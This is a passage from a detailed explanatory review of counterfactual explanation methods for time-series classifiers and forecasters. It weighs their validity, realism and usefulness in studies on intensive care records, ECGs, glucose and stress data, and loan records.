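No single swap brings the risk below 0.50, so the program keeps the one that lowers it most, breathing rate, and tries adding each of the other two channels. Adding oxygen saturation brings the risk below 0.50. The explanation is therefore that the model would have classed her as low-risk if she had had the other patient's breathing rate and oxygen saturation.

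In symbols, CoMTE looks for the set of channels A that solves this problem:

minimise (1 − p(x′))² + λ · (number of channels in A)

Here x′ is her record with the channels in A replaced, p(x′) is the model's probability for the desired class, and λ sets the penalty for each extra channel. Ates and colleagues prove that finding the best explanation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. With three channels, a program could try all seven combinations, but with 199 there are about 8 × 10⁵⁹. The step-by-step search needs at most 19,900 trials for each distractor. However, it can miss a pair of channels that works only in combination, and so report three channels when two would be enough. Ates and colleagues also offer a faster search, which starts from random sets of channels and keeps any small change that improves the result.

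All the replacement channels come from one distractor so that a solution always exists. If nothing else works, the program can swap every channel and end up with the distractor's own record. Channels from several patients might never combine into a low-risk record. Using a real case also lets the reader look up what else is known about it. Ates and colleagues had system logs in mind, and a doctor might consult the other patient's notes.

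The stopping rule strongly affects the explanation. Ates and colleagues set their target probability at 0.95 and put no penalty on explanations of up to three channels. With those settings, the search would not stop at a risk of 0.44, because the probability of the low-risk class would be only 0.56. It would also swap the heart rate and return the other patient's entire record. To get the two-channel explanation, the hospital has to set the target at its own decision threshold.

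CoMTE doesn't show when during the day the breathing rate mattered, because it replaces all 24 hours of it. The mixture of channels may also be unrealistic, for example if it pairs the patient's racing heart with someone else's calm breathing. Schlegel and Seidl observe that most methods don't coordinate channels and rely on the model to give unrealistic combinations a poor score, which it may not do.

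### Gradient search

Another approach calculates the changes instead of copying them. For a neural network, a program can compute the gradient, which shows how much the output would respond to a tiny change in each input value. The program then moves all the values a small step in the direction that most reduces the penalised loss from the loan example (distance from the target output plus distance from the original input), and repeats the process. This is usually fast, but it requires access to the model's internals or a way to approximate its gradients. It doesn't work directly on decision trees, because their output changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient.

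Without further constraints, gradient search tends to change nearly every time point slightly. Schlegel and Seidl found in tests that unconstrained searches could modify over 70% of time points, while evolutionary methods sometimes changed as little as 10%. In their example of a car sensor recording, gradient search might reverse the classification by shifting the whole series slightly downward, whereas Native Guide might replace a single oscillation. The shift can be smaller in total, but an engineer can't connect it to any event in the engine.

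*Glacier* (Wang, 2024) introduces a gradient search with constraints that favour changes at some time points over others. Extremum's web page about the method, also titled *Glacier*, from Stockholm University, lists an unconstrained setting and an example-specific one, in which a separate explanation method picks out the important segments of each recording. A global setting uses one set of constraints for all recordings. Constraints make the result easier to read but leave the search fewer ways to reach the desired class.

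Glacier can also search in a compressed representation, as can its predecessor LatentCF++. Both use an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained to copy their input through a bottleneck. One network, the encoder, turns a recording of perhaps 500 values into a short code z of perhaps 16 numbers, and the other, the decoder, reconstructs the recording from the code. The search then changes the code instead of the recording:

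minimise λ · (loss for missing the desired class on dec(z)) + d(x, dec(z))

Here dec(z) is the decoded recording. Because the decoder has learned to produce series like those in the training data, a small change to the code usually changes the whole curve coherently, without adding jitter. However, if the autoencoder reconstructs the original recording imperfectly, some of the differences between the original and the counterfactual are reconstruction errors unrelated to the decision. Changes to the code also tend to affect many time points at once. *Counterfactual Explanations via Latent Structure for Time Series Classification* (Yamaguchi, Kaji and colleagues, 2026) addresses this second problem with a representation that allows edits to a few separate time segments.

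Gradient search doesn't guarantee validity, because it may get stuck or stop before the class changes. Reports on Glacier's validity conflict. Wang tested it on 40 public datasets and found its validity comparable to that of the best of three competitors. Kostrzewa and colleagues ran one of its settings on six datasets, and it changed the class in fewer than half of the cases on each dataset and in none on two of them. They used their own classifier, so the difference may come from the setting, the classifier or how hard it was to change each model's prediction. A program that uses gradient search needs to check that each result changes the class before showing it to anyone.

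### Keeping the result realistic with soft-DTW

Kostrzewa and colleagues proposed a different remedy in March 2026. Their gradient search changes the recording directly, without an autoencoder, but pulls it towards real recordings of the desired class. Measuring how similar two recordings are is difficult because two heartbeats can have the same shape but peak at slightly different moments, and the point-by-point distance between them would then be quite large.

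Dynamic time warping (DTW) handles this by allowing one series to stretch or pause relative to the other. For example, the series 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0 differ at two time points, so their straight-line distance is √2, or about 1.41. DTW can match both leading zeros in the first series to the single leading zero in the second, the peak to the peak, and the final zero in the first to both remaining zeros in the second. Every matched pair is equal, so the DTW distance is 0. In general, DTW considers every alignment that keeps the time points in order and uses the one with the smallest total difference between matched points.

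Taking the lowest cost causes a problem for gradient search. When two alignments are equally good, a tiny change to the series can switch the minimum from one to the other, and the gradient is undefined at that point. Soft-DTW replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation. For alignment costs a₁, a₂ and so on, it computes:

−γ · log(e^(−a₁/γ) + e^(−a₂/γ) + …)

With costs of 2 and 3 and γ = 1, the result is about 1.69, a blend in which the cheaper alignment counts for more. With γ = 0.1 it is almost exactly 2, the true minimum. Kostrzewa and colleagues use γ = 1 and put the soft-DTW distance into this loss:

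minimise (mean squared change) + (mean absolute change) + λ · [max(0, τ − p(x′)) + D(x′)]

The mean squared change keeps the counterfactual close to the original, and the mean absolute change favours concentrated edits. The term with τ is zero once the model gives the desired class a probability of at least τ, so it doesn't push the probability any higher. D(x′) is the average soft-DTW distance from x′ to the ten nearest recordings in the desired class. Unlike Native Guide, the method doesn't copy from these recordings, so it doesn't create abrupt joins.

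In their tests, the method reversed the class every time on seven of eight datasets and 97.5% of the time on the other. On CBF, a set of simulated curves, its counterfactuals had an average DTW distance of 0.19 from the nearest real members of the desired class, compared with 1.42 for Glacier. Part of that advantage arises because the method minimises almost the same quantity that the test measures. The advantage also came with larger changes to the original series. The total absolute change on CBF was 9.9, against 4.1 for Glacier, although Glacier's smaller changes reversed the class only 36% of the time. The method therefore suits a reader who wants to see what a realistic low-risk recording would look like more than one who wants the smallest change that alters the model's decision.

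### Evolutionary search

Gradient search combines all its goals into one number, so someone has to decide in advance how to weigh sparsity against proximity. Evolutionary search postpones that choice by returning a group of alternatives. It starts with a population of candidate counterfactuals. In each of a set number of rounds, it scores the candidates on several criteria, keeps the better ones, and produces new candidates by combining pairs and making random changes.

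Suppose candidate A changes 8 readings by a total of 60 units, B changes 20 readings by a total of 40, and C changes 25 readings by a total of 50. B changes fewer readings than C and by a smaller total, so the program ranks C lower. A changes fewer readings than B but by a larger total, so the program keeps both. The candidates that no other candidate beats on both counts form the Pareto front, and the reader can choose between a few large changes and many small ones.

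TSEvo (2022) applies this approach to time series, with proximity, sparsity and plausibility as its criteria. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any kind of model. Multi-SpaCE (Refoyo, 2025) adds contiguity as a criterion, which favours changes in unbroken stretches over changes scattered across the recording. The drawback is that the program has to run the model many times. According to Schlegel and Seidl, reported times for a single explanation range from minutes to hours.

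CONFETTI, introduced in *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* (Paredes Cetina, Benguessoum and colleagues, 2025), combines substitution with evolutionary search to make the search smaller. Much like Native Guide, it starts by finding the nearest unlike neighbour and its most important stretch of time. It copies that stretch across all channels and lengthens it until the model gives the desired class at least a chosen probability. An evolutionary search then chooses which individual values within the stretch to take from the neighbour and which to leave unchanged. The program scores the candidates on the model's confidence, the number of values changed and the total distance, and then tries shorter stretches.

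For the invented patient, a six-hour stretch with three channels contains 18 values, which allows 2¹⁸ (262,144) combinations, compared with 2⁷² for the whole day. The result can also be more specific than CoMTE's. For example, it might replace only her breathing rate from 2 to 5 a.m. and her oxygen saturation from 3 to 5 a.m.

Paredes Cetina and colleagues describe their method as valid by design because it discards any candidate below the chosen probability. However, it returns no explanation if the model's confidence is too low for every recorded case in the other class. For some types of model, it also can't compute the importance scores and has to search without them.

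### Generators trained in advance

The methods described so far run a new search for every time series. A hospital that wants an explanation for each alarm, or a lender that refuses thousands of people a week, might prefer to train a neural network once to turn any time series into a counterfactual, and then run that network for each explanation.

*Generating Sparse Counterfactual Explanations For Multivariate Time Series* (Lang, Ilg and colleagues, 2022) presents SPARCE, a method that trains two networks against each other. The generator receives a recording and outputs the changes to add to it. The discriminator learns to tell the resulting counterfactuals from real recordings of the desired class, and the generator's loss rises whenever the discriminator succeeds. The model being explained classifies the counterfactuals to show whether the class has changed. Further terms in the loss penalise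 the size and number of the changes, and sudden differences between the changes at neighbouring time points.

A network rarely outputs exactly zero, so an ordinary generator changes every value slightly. Lang and colleagues solve this by having the generator output two non-negative numbers for each value and using their difference as the change. Both numbers can easily be zero, which leaves the value unchanged. The user can also choose in advance which channels must stay fixed. In recordings of people catching a ball, for example, the generator could change the catcher's posture but not the path of the ball.

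Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues trained a generator by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, in *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (November 2026). An encoder compresses the recording into a code. A network called the actor takes this code, the current class and the desired class, and outputs a new code, which a decoder turns back into a recording. The reward is 1 if the model being explained puts that recording in the desired class and 0 if it doesn't. Each attempt is a single decision with an immediate reward, which makes the problem much simpler than learning to play a game.

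A reward of 0 or 1 does not show the actor which direction to move in. Li and colleagues therefore train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward for any proposed code. Because these predictions vary smoothly, the program can use the critic's gradient to improve the actor without access to the internals of the model being explained. Another term in the training objective penalises distance from the original recording. After 50,000 training steps, the actor produces a counterfactual in milliseconds.

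Li and colleagues tested the method on 13 public datasets with one channel each. On average, it reversed the predicted class about 95% of the time. Two of the competing methods often came close to 100% but fell below 70% on some datasets. The new method's counterfactuals were also less like outliers according to three standard detectors. But their total distance from the originals was greater than with methods that change the recording directly, because the decoder spreads each change over many time points. On small datasets, training took longer than running a separate search for every recording, but on the largest, the trained generator was the fastest method overall.

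At a success rate of 95%, one person in twenty gets a false explanation, because the changed record would not have changed the decision. The organisation can easily detect these failures by running the model on the changed record, and could then use a slower method such as CoMTE for those cases.

### Forecasts need a target range

A classifier puts a whole recording in a class, so a counterfactual has a clear aim: a different class. A forecasting model predicts a series of future values, such as a patient's glucose over the next few hours or a borrower's balance over the next few months. There is no class to change. The user instead specifies a target range, with a lower limit Lₜ and an upper limit Uₜ for each future time t, and the program looks for the smallest change to the input that brings the forecast within it:

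minimise d(x, x′) subject to Lₜ ≤ ŷₜ(x′) ≤ Uₜ for every t

Here ŷₜ(x′) is the forecast for time t from the changed input. The range can be flat, as when a doctor wants glucose to stay between 80 and 140 mg/dL, or slope, as when a lender wants a balance to fall steadily. A counterfactual can be partly valid. If nine of twelve forecast values fall within the range, it is 75% valid by the usual measure, so someone has to decide what percentage is enough.

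ForecastCF, from 2023, was among the first methods for this problem. It uses gradient search, starting afresh for each input. ConTex, which Voets, Tercan and colleagues (2026), in *ConTex*, introduced in June 2026, instead trains a network once for all inputs and targets. For each time point in the input, the network outputs a mask m between 0 and 1, showing whether a change is needed there, and a strength s, which may be positive or negative. The counterfactual is:

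x′ₜ = xₜ + mₜ · sₜ

A mask of 0.9 and a strength of −30 would lower a glucose reading by 27, while a mask of 0.01 with the same strength would leave it almost unchanged. Separating the mask from the strength makes it easier to confine the changes to a few time points, and readers can see from the mask where those changes are. When Voets and colleagues trained a version without this separation, slightly more of the forecast fell within the target range, but the program changed more of the input.

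Voets and colleagues compared ConTex with ForecastCF on four public datasets, using four forecasting models on each. In all 16 combinations, ConTex brought more of the forecast within the target range. After 5 to 70 minutes of initial training, ConTex took about 0.007 seconds per input, compared with 32 to 108 seconds for ForecastCF in one representative test. ForecastCF made smaller changes to the input in every combination, although a small change is not much use if it misses the target. The comparison was hard for ForecastCF because Voets and colleagues fixed the targets in advance, whereas ForecastCF's designers had adapted the target to each input.

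ConTex does not explicitly check whether its counterfactuals are plausible. A simpler method, which looked up a recorded case with a suitable forecast, kept 89% of forecast values in range on average, compared with 91% for ConTex, and used cases that had actually occurred.

### Changing the future instead of the past

ConTex changes the model's inputs, which are readings the monitor has already taken, although Voets and colleagues present it as guidance on how to alter present conditions to reach a desired future. In a master's thesis, *Applying Counterfactual Explanations and Multivariate Forecasting to Medical Prediction Tasks*, Meyer (2025) objects to this whole approach because the past is fixed. For example, telling a patient with diabetes that her forecast would be normal if her glucose had been 30 lower an hour ago explains something about the model but doesn't tell her what to do.

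The objection applies only to counterfactuals used as advice. Past values are what matter to a borrower checking her file for errors or a developer looking for faults in the model.

Counterfactuals give more usable advice if they change only inputs that somebody controls. *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (Kinjo, 2025) distinguishes the series to forecast, such as sales, from outside inputs that affect it, such as advertising and the weather. Its method can change the advertising but not the weather or past sales. It minimises the gap between the forecast and the target plus a penalty for changing the inputs, which can be higher for inputs that are expensive to adjust. In a hospital, the equivalent would be to change the insulin dose and let the model predict the glucose, instead of editing the glucose reading directly.

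Kinjo still changes the most recent past inputs, partly to investigate what caused an outcome and partly because future inputs don't exist yet, so a program has no baseline for measuring the size of a change.

Meyer avoids this problem by forecasting the inputs as well. The method first predicts a patient's glucose and her future insulin, carbohydrate intake and exercise, assuming she carries on as usual. If the predicted glucose leaves the safe range, a gradient search changes the predicted inputs until the glucose returns to that range. The counterfactual is then a different plan for the coming hours, and the method measures its distance from what she would probably have done anyway.

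Glucose can't drop from 200 to 120 at once, so the target moves gradually. With a starting value g₀, a goal g* and S steps to reach it, the target after i steps is:

g₀ + (g* − g₀) · (i/S)^p

If S is 8, the target at the halfway point is 160 when p = 1 and 180 when p = 2, because the target changes more gradually at first when p = 2. The permitted range extends above and below this line by a set distance that depends on how much the patient's glucose normally varies.

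Three constraints keep the plan realistic. The program keeps every value within a permitted range, so it can't suggest a negative amount of insulin. It adds a penalty for plans that differ from every recorded sequence of inputs, and another for changes at times when the patient could not act, such as a meal in the middle of the night. A similar method could propose a borrower's payments over the next six months, starting from what she would probably pay otherwise.

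This answers the objection about the past, but such a plan depends on predicting both what the patient would have done and how her glucose would respond if she did something else. Meyer acknowledges that inaccurate forecasts could produce misleading or clinically implausible suggestions. The search guarantees at most that the model's forecast enters the safe range, and the patient's actual glucose may not.

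### Choosing a method

The table compares the families of methods for classification. The last column is a judgement based on how the methods work, not on studies of users.

| Family | Reaches the desired class | Realism | Time per explanation | Reader it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution (Native Guide, CoMTE) | Yes, if a suitable recorded case exists | Real values, but joins or channel mixtures may be odd | Usually short | Doctor or loan officer who can compare two cases |
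| Gradient search (LatentCF++, Glacier) | No guarantee | Weak unless constraints or a compressed representation help | Usually short | Developer with access to the model |
| Evolutionary search (TSEvo, CONFETTI) | Yes, if the program discards failures and finds at least one success | Depends on the criteria and the source of the values | Minutes to hours | Analyst who wants several alternatives |
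| Trained generators (SPARCE, policy learning) | Usually | Often good, but depends on training | Milliseconds, after training | Organisation that explains many cases |

Unlike this table, Schlegel and Seidl rate validity "high" for gradient methods and only "medium-high" for substitution, because a suitable neighbour may be missing. Their ratings summarise what researchers have reported, and most report near-perfect success on their own benchmarks. The guarantee for substitution also does not hold if a program limits how much it may copy.

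Substitution gives professionals parts of a real record to check, but it may be unsuitable for patients and borrowers because it shows them another person's data. A trained generator doesn't show anyone's actual record, but an organisation that replaces its model has to retrain the generator too. People who want advice need a method that changes future inputs they control and runs fast enough for them to use the result, such as a plan for the next hour's insulin.

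## Demonstrations on patient and credit records

Much of the evidence on counterfactual explanations for time series comes from data that hospitals, device makers and lenders had already collected. Researchers train a model on some of the records, or use an existing one, and run a counterfactual method on cases the model has not seen, without affecting anyone's treatment or loan. They report how often the model's output changed and how much of the input the method altered, and a few also ask experts for their opinion.

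Most of these studies concern patients. Some change a patient's recording directly, for example by altering a stretch of a heart trace, while others first reduce the recording to a table of averages and counts. A doctor can inspect an altered heart trace, but no one can act on it as advice. Suggestions that a patient could follow, such as walking more before lunch, come mostly from the studies that use tables.

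### Intensive care records

In 2021, Wang, Samsten and Papapetrou applied counterfactuals to survival predictions for cardiovascular patients in intensive care. Often nobody can directly make the changes that would turn a prediction of death into one of survival. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) gives examples from a model that classes intensive care patients as ready or not ready for discharge. To be classed as ready, one patient would have to come off the ventilator, and her heart rate, sodium and creatinine (a waste product that healthy kidneys remove) would all have to fall. Staff can wean her off the ventilator, but they can lower her creatinine only by treating whatever is wrong with her kidneys, and the counterfactual doesn't name a treatment. The model wrongly classed another patient as not ready, though he was one clear step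 away from the ready class. The paper suggests that a doctor would probably trust her own judgement in such a case, especially if the patient's measurements were improving. The counterfactual is useful here because it shows how close the model came to classing him as ready.

In *TraCE*, Clark, Small and colleagues (2023) use counterfactuals to score whether a patient is getting better. They took 17 measurements, including heart rate and breathing rate, from 30,860 hospital stays in the MIMIC-IV database, and trained a small neural network to class each time point as "not ready for discharge", "ready for discharge" or "mortality". At each time point, their program looks up three similar cases that ended in discharge and three that ended in death, then checks whether the patient's next measurements move towards the discharge cases and away from the deaths. The score runs from −1 to 1 and depends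 mainly on the direction of movement.

In a test on 1,000 stays, the average score was 0.082 for the 500 patients who went home and −0.030 for the 500 who died. The difference is much too large to be due to chance, but individual scores varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.137 and 0.068 respectively. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a patient who went home would outscore a patient who died about 77% of the time. Each average also covers the whole stay, including the last readings, when the outcome may already have been obvious. Clark and colleagues show one patient whose score signalled decline one time point before the neural network's estimate of the risk of death rose. That would be valuable if it happened regularly, but one example can't show that it does.

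*Generating Feasible and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Outcome Prediction of Business Processes* (2024) presents counterfactuals that change the hospital's actions rather than the patient's measurements. Its data are an event log for sepsis patients at a Dutch hospital, starting with each patient's registration in the emergency department. Each counterfactual is a different sequence of events for which the model no longer predicts admission to intensive care. One pattern, registration followed by admission to an ordinary ward, occurs only among patients who avoided intensive care. Staff control where they admit a patient, so this is easier to act on than a lower creatinine level. But they presumably send patients to an ordinary ward because those patients are less ill, and sending a sicker patient there would not improve her condition.

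### Heart traces and brain recordings

A standard heart trace, or ECG, records the heart's electrical activity from twelve angles, called leads. Each trace here lasts about ten seconds and contains 49,152 values, or 4,096 per lead. In *UniCoMTE*, Li, Sencan and colleagues (2025) adapted the channel-swapping method CoMTE to these traces, so that it can replace a stretch of one lead with the same stretch from another person's trace. They applied it to an existing neural network that detects six abnormalities, including fast, slow and irregular heartbeats. The replacement stretches came from a public collection of 345,779 traces, and the tests used a separate set of 827 that cardiologists had labelled.

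The neural network classed 149 of the test traces as abnormal. UniCoMTE had to replace an average of 2.93 stretches of a trace, and most often only two, before the network classed it as normal. Li and colleagues compare this with SHAP scores for every point in the trace and with LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single case and lists the most influential features. They conclude that UniCoMTE is easier to understand because its explanations have fewer parts. The comparison is weak evidence for this, since LIME listed ten features because they had set it to list ten, and a program could just as easily show a doctor only the three regions with the highest SHAP scores.

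They also tested whether one explanation could account for several of the neural network's mistakes. They took a normal trace that it had wrongly classed as abnormal, found the replacements that corrected the mistake, and made the same replacements in other traces with the same error. This corrected between 43% and 58% of them, depending on the abnormality, although the 43% comes from a group of only eight traces. The network therefore seems to make some mistakes for recurring reasons, which is useful for a developer to know.

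UniCoMTE is unusual among these studies because clinicians rated the results. Seven clinicians specialising in cardiology saw abnormal traces with the counterfactual drawn in red underneath, and rated how far it made the signs of the abnormality more apparent, from 1 (misleading) to 5 (very helpful). The average was 3.69, just below "helpful". Counterfactuals for right bundle branch block, a delay in the signal to one side of the heart, scored highest, at 4.04. Those for sinus bradycardia, a slow but regular heartbeat, scored lowest, at 3.11, with ratings split between high and low.

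Only four traces received mostly unfavourable ratings. In one, the replacement came from a recording with flat or distorted stretches, probably because an electrode had come loose. Two others were meant to show a normal trace for a patient with a slow heartbeat, but the heart rate in the counterfactual was still about 50 beats a minute. In the fourth, the counterfactual removed one abnormality but introduced another, a block in the signal between the upper and lower chambers. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to faulty recordings, inconsistent labels and differences between patients' hearts. Their method also searches for a trace that the neural network would classify as normal, which a cardiologist may still judge abnormal.

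The clinicians did not rate SHAP, LIME or any other method, so the study doesn't show whether another method would have scored higher than 3.69. They saw only traces that the neural network had classified correctly, so the ratings don't show whether a counterfactual would help a doctor notice the network's mistakes. One of the clinicians thanked for taking part is also a co-author. The paper also gives the number of traces as 47 in one place and 60 in another. The results support some clinicians' view that the pictures could help train doctors, but Li and colleagues did not test whether the pictures improved anyone's diagnoses.

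*COunterfactual Reasoning for Temporal EXplanations* (Zannotti, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) presents CORTEX, which explains a model's decisions about whether a seizure appears in an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from sensors on the head. CORTEX searches past recordings for relevant cases, then filters them by how much their structure differs, how far apart they are in time and how robust the resulting explanation is. Zannotti and colleagues report validity 3.73 times as high as that of competing methods, and no implausible counterfactuals.

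Validity can't exceed 1, so the competing figure in that ratio was at most about 0.27. The other methods must have failed on most of these recordings, even though many methods report near-perfect validity on standard benchmarks. Benchmark scores may therefore be a poor guide to how a method will perform on a particular hospital's data. A patient can't choose her brain activity, so the likely reader of a CORTEX explanation is a neurologist who wants to know why the model raised an alarm.

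### Glucose, stress and mood

Wearable devices also record things that people can change, such as how much they walk. *LLM-Powered Prediction of Hyperglycemia and Discovery of Behavioral Treatment Pathways from Wearables* (Mamun, Arefeen and colleagues, 2025) uses data from ten adults working full-time who wore a glucose monitor and an activity sensor over five weeks of a clinical trial. The trial delivered restaurant lunches on working days, so the researchers knew what was in them. Their system, GlucoLens, predicts whether a person's glucose will rise too high after lunch. It uses up to 31 features, such as grams of fibre, minutes of sitting and average overnight glucose, rather than reading the glucose curve directly.

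Mamun and colleagues generated the counterfactuals with DiCE. In one example, the model predicted high glucose for a person who had eaten 1 g of fibre and spent 9 minutes stepping. It would have predicted normal glucose if the person had eaten 5 g of fibre or spent 39 minutes stepping. A person could make either change by choosing a different lunch or taking a half-hour walk. Every counterfactual changed the model's prediction (a validity of 1.000), and the counterfactuals altered two features on average.

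Another example shows what to avoid. The model predicted normal glucose for one person but would have predicted high glucose if she had sat for 100 minutes longer, eaten 47 more calories, had lunch at noon instead of 1 p.m. and started work at 6 a.m. instead of 11 p.m. Mamun and colleagues acknowledge that the times of work and lunch may not affect glucose directly and could reflect something else, such as breakfast. Someone who delayed lunch by an hour because of this explanation might therefore gain nothing.

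Researchers from the same university have since asked language models to write the counterfactuals. In *Counterfactual Modeling with Fine-Tuned LLMs for Health Intervention Design and Sensor Data*, Soumma, Arefeen and colleagues (2026) used AI-READI, a public dataset on type 2 diabetes with 1,067 participants who wore sensors for ten days. Their classifier predicts whether a person's stress, as estimated by a wristband from variations in heart rate, is high or moderate. It uses 12 features, including sleep stages, average glucose and steps. The researchers give the language model a person's values and a list of features it must not change, such as age and sex, and ask for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. They then run the classifier on the answer.

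The table shows some of the study's results. Each cell gives separate figures for the two classes. "Within range", the study's measure of plausibility, is the percentage of counterfactuals whose values lie within the range seen in the data.

| Method | Validity | Features changed | Within range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | 0.44 / 0.53 | 1.1 / 1.3 | 33 / 35 |
| DiCE | 0.67 / 0.58 | 2.3 / 2.4 | 100 / 99 |
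| CFNOW | 0.85 / 0.84 | 2.9 / 3.0 | 100 / 99 |
| GPT-4o, no examples in the prompt | 0.91 / 0.89 | 3.6 / 3.8 | 85 / 82 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 0.99 / 0.92 | 4.4 / 4.0 | 99 / 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, as released | 0.62 / 0.68 | 4.6 / 3.8 | 91 / 78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after further training | 0.99 / 0.98 | 1.8 / 1.9 | 99 / 99 |

A small language model with further training on the dataset did best overall. It is several generations old, so current models may need less of this training. Only a third of NICE's counterfactuals fell within the range of the data, which is puzzling because NICE copies values from a real recorded case, so nearly all of them should. NICE may not have been run as its designers intended.

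Soumma and colleagues criticise DiCE and CFNOW for changing how much deep sleep a person gets, which people can't control directly, and say that their own models concentrate on steps and glucose. But in their worked example, an 81-year-old man with high predicted stress, the language model raises deep sleep from 30.1% to 35% and REM (dreaming) sleep from 15.4% to 20%, and lowers average glucose from 210.8 to 180 mg/dL. It doesn't change his very low step count. Soumma and colleagues interpret the changes as better sleep habits and tighter glucose control. Those are reasonable goals, but the patient still has to work out how to meet them. If high glucose raises the wristband's stress estimate only because both reflect poor health, meeting these goals might not lower his stress.

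The counterfactuals did improve predictions, a benefit that researchers can demonstrate with recorded data by checking the predictions against what actually happened. Soumma and colleagues removed half of the high-stress cases from the training data, which lowered a classifier's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) from 0.68 to 0.58. Adding counterfactuals from the further-trained Llama model raised the score to about 0.71, slightly above the original. If the Llama model had already learned from the removed cases, part of the gain may come from them. Better predictions benefit the developer, but they benefit patients only if they lead to better care.

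Counterfactuals about mood are harder to evaluate. *Evaluating the Quality of Counterfactual Explanations in Multivariate Time-Series* (2025) uses data from people who repeatedly answered short questionnaires about their daily lives, and generates counterfactuals for times when their mental health was getting worse. It proposes judging these at three levels. For each explanation, the researchers check which features change, how close it is to the original and how confident the model is. For each time point, they group similar explanations to count the distinct alternatives. For each person, they track how the explanations vary over time, which could show whether a patient gets consistent suggestions or a different one every day. Whether the patient can act on a suggestion depends on which features it changes. A suggestion to sleep more might be useful, but telling an anxious person that she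 would have been better off less anxious only describes the goal.

### From a changed prediction to a better outcome

A counterfactual is valid if it changes the model's output. This has little to do with clinical validity, which concerns whether the result corresponds to something true about the patient. Mamun and colleagues nevertheless take the perfect validity of their glucose counterfactuals as a sign of "strong potential for clinical validity".

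A counterfactual can do well on all the usual criteria even when acting on it changes only the decision and not the person's underlying condition. For example, a visitor might take cough drops to get past a hospital's Covid screening. If the drops work, the counterfactual without a cough is valid, changes one feature, and is plausible and easy to act on, but he is just as infectious as before.

Results for DiCE show that validity depends heavily on factors unrelated to medicine. It scored 1.000 in the glucose study but only 0.67 and 0.58 in the stress study. The studies differed in data, classifiers and perhaps settings, any of which could affect how often the search succeeded. Schlegel and Seidl observe that validity rarely distinguishes methods. Although a low score still counts against a method, a high score only means that its explanations are correct about the model.

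The GlucoLens model was 79% accurate when the same people could appear in both the training and test data. When Mamun and colleagues tested it on someone it had not seen, its accuracy fell to 60%. It rose to 69% after they added artificial training data and two of the person's own data points. As a rough illustration, suppose the model were right about 69% of actual lunches and 69% of altered ones, and its errors on the two were unrelated. The figure for altered lunches is a guess, because nobody ate them. Under these assumptions, the model would be right about both lunches only 48% of the time, even though all the counterfactuals would be valid.

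There is still good reason to believe the advice about fibre and walking. Mamun and colleagues cite clinical research showing that fibre slows the absorption of glucose and that physical activity lowers glucose levels. This research is much better evidence for the advice than the validity score. It supports the direction of the change but not the exact amount, so it is still unknown whether 5 g of fibre would have been enough for this person. Mamun and colleagues say that the suggested changes need testing in clinical trials.

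Mamun and colleagues trained and tested a model that predicts glucose on records from a trial. After a normal week, participants were prompted to stand more for two weeks and to move more for another two, in random order. Comparing glucose between these periods could have shown whether moving more helped this group, but not whether any particular counterfactual was right.

*Harder to mend than to break?*, a study of heart disease prediction, found that turning an unhealthy prediction into a healthy one took more changes than the reverse, and suggests that health itself may have this asymmetry. That may be true, but a model could also show this pattern simply because the unhealthy cases in its training data were more varied or more numerous. The number of changes also depended on the counterfactual algorithm, so it does not directly measure how hard it is for a patient to recover.

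Researchers can still use recorded data to test whether a method works on real recordings, how often it fails and how long it takes. Experts can judge whether the results make medical sense, and their objections can reveal faults in the data or the model, as they did with the slow heartbeats. But a record contains only what happened under the treatment the patient received, so it can't directly show how she would have fared under another.

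Researchers can sometimes estimate that from records, but it takes a different kind of study. *LifeLong Digital Twin* (2026), which models people's health over many years, says researchers have to define exactly which effect they want to estimate, state the assumptions that would make the estimate possible, and design a test that deals with confounding, selection and changes in how often patients are measured. Confounding arises when something else affects both the treatment and the outcome, as when doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients. Selection matters because the people in a dataset may not resemble those who will receive the advice. The frequency of measurement matters because staff check sicker patients more often, so a gap in the record may be a sign of good health. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) similarly argues that causal models can help make counterfactual explanations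 actionable.

Even studies that set out to predict real outcomes have not shown that their predictions hold when someone actually intervenes. *Personalized Counterfactual Framework* (2025) uses wearable data to estimate how changes in behaviour would affect a person's heart rate and sleep score, and finds that the predicted effects vary greatly between people. It leaves comparison with real interventions to future work. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) describes reliable simulation for individual patients as still infeasible, because a patient's course depends on both complex physiology and doctors' decisions. To test its own simulator, it changes a patient's age, creatinine or C-reactive protein (a sign of inflammation) and examines how the simulated outcomes respond. Higher mortality among older simulated patients would show that the simulator has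 learned a familiar pattern, but not that it can predict the effect of lowering someone's creatinine.

### Loans and other financial records

Financial demonstrations mostly use tables with one row per applicant. *MCCE* (Aas, Redelmeier and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example of a rejected loan application, with features such as income, age and number of credit cards. This research often uses two public datasets. German credit describes 1,000 loan applicants, and a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO describes people who applied for credit secured on their homes.

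These tables include some information about the past, such as the number of months since an applicant's last late payment, but they reduce each history to a few numbers. Suppose one borrower used 10% of her credit limit in January and 10 percentage points more each month, reaching 60% in June. Another started at 60% and fell steadily to 10%. Both averaged 35%, so a model given only the average would treat them alike and produce the same counterfactual for both. A model given the monthly figures could distinguish the borrower getting into difficulty from the one getting out of it, and its counterfactuals could reflect that difference.

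The datasets used to test time-series methods suggest that few researchers have tried them on financial data. Schlegel and Seidl's survey names four common benchmarks, which cover heartbeats, epilepsy, car sensor readings and spoken Arabic digits. *Info-CELS* (2024) tests its method on seven datasets, in categories that include heart traces, motion and sensor readings but not finance. Eleven datasets are a small sample, and banks may have run tests that they did not publish, but the imbalance between health and finance fits the rest of the evidence. Schlegel and Seidl cite the work on intensive care patients as an example of counterfactuals in healthcare, but for finance they only suggest possible uses, such as comparing investment or risk management scenarios.

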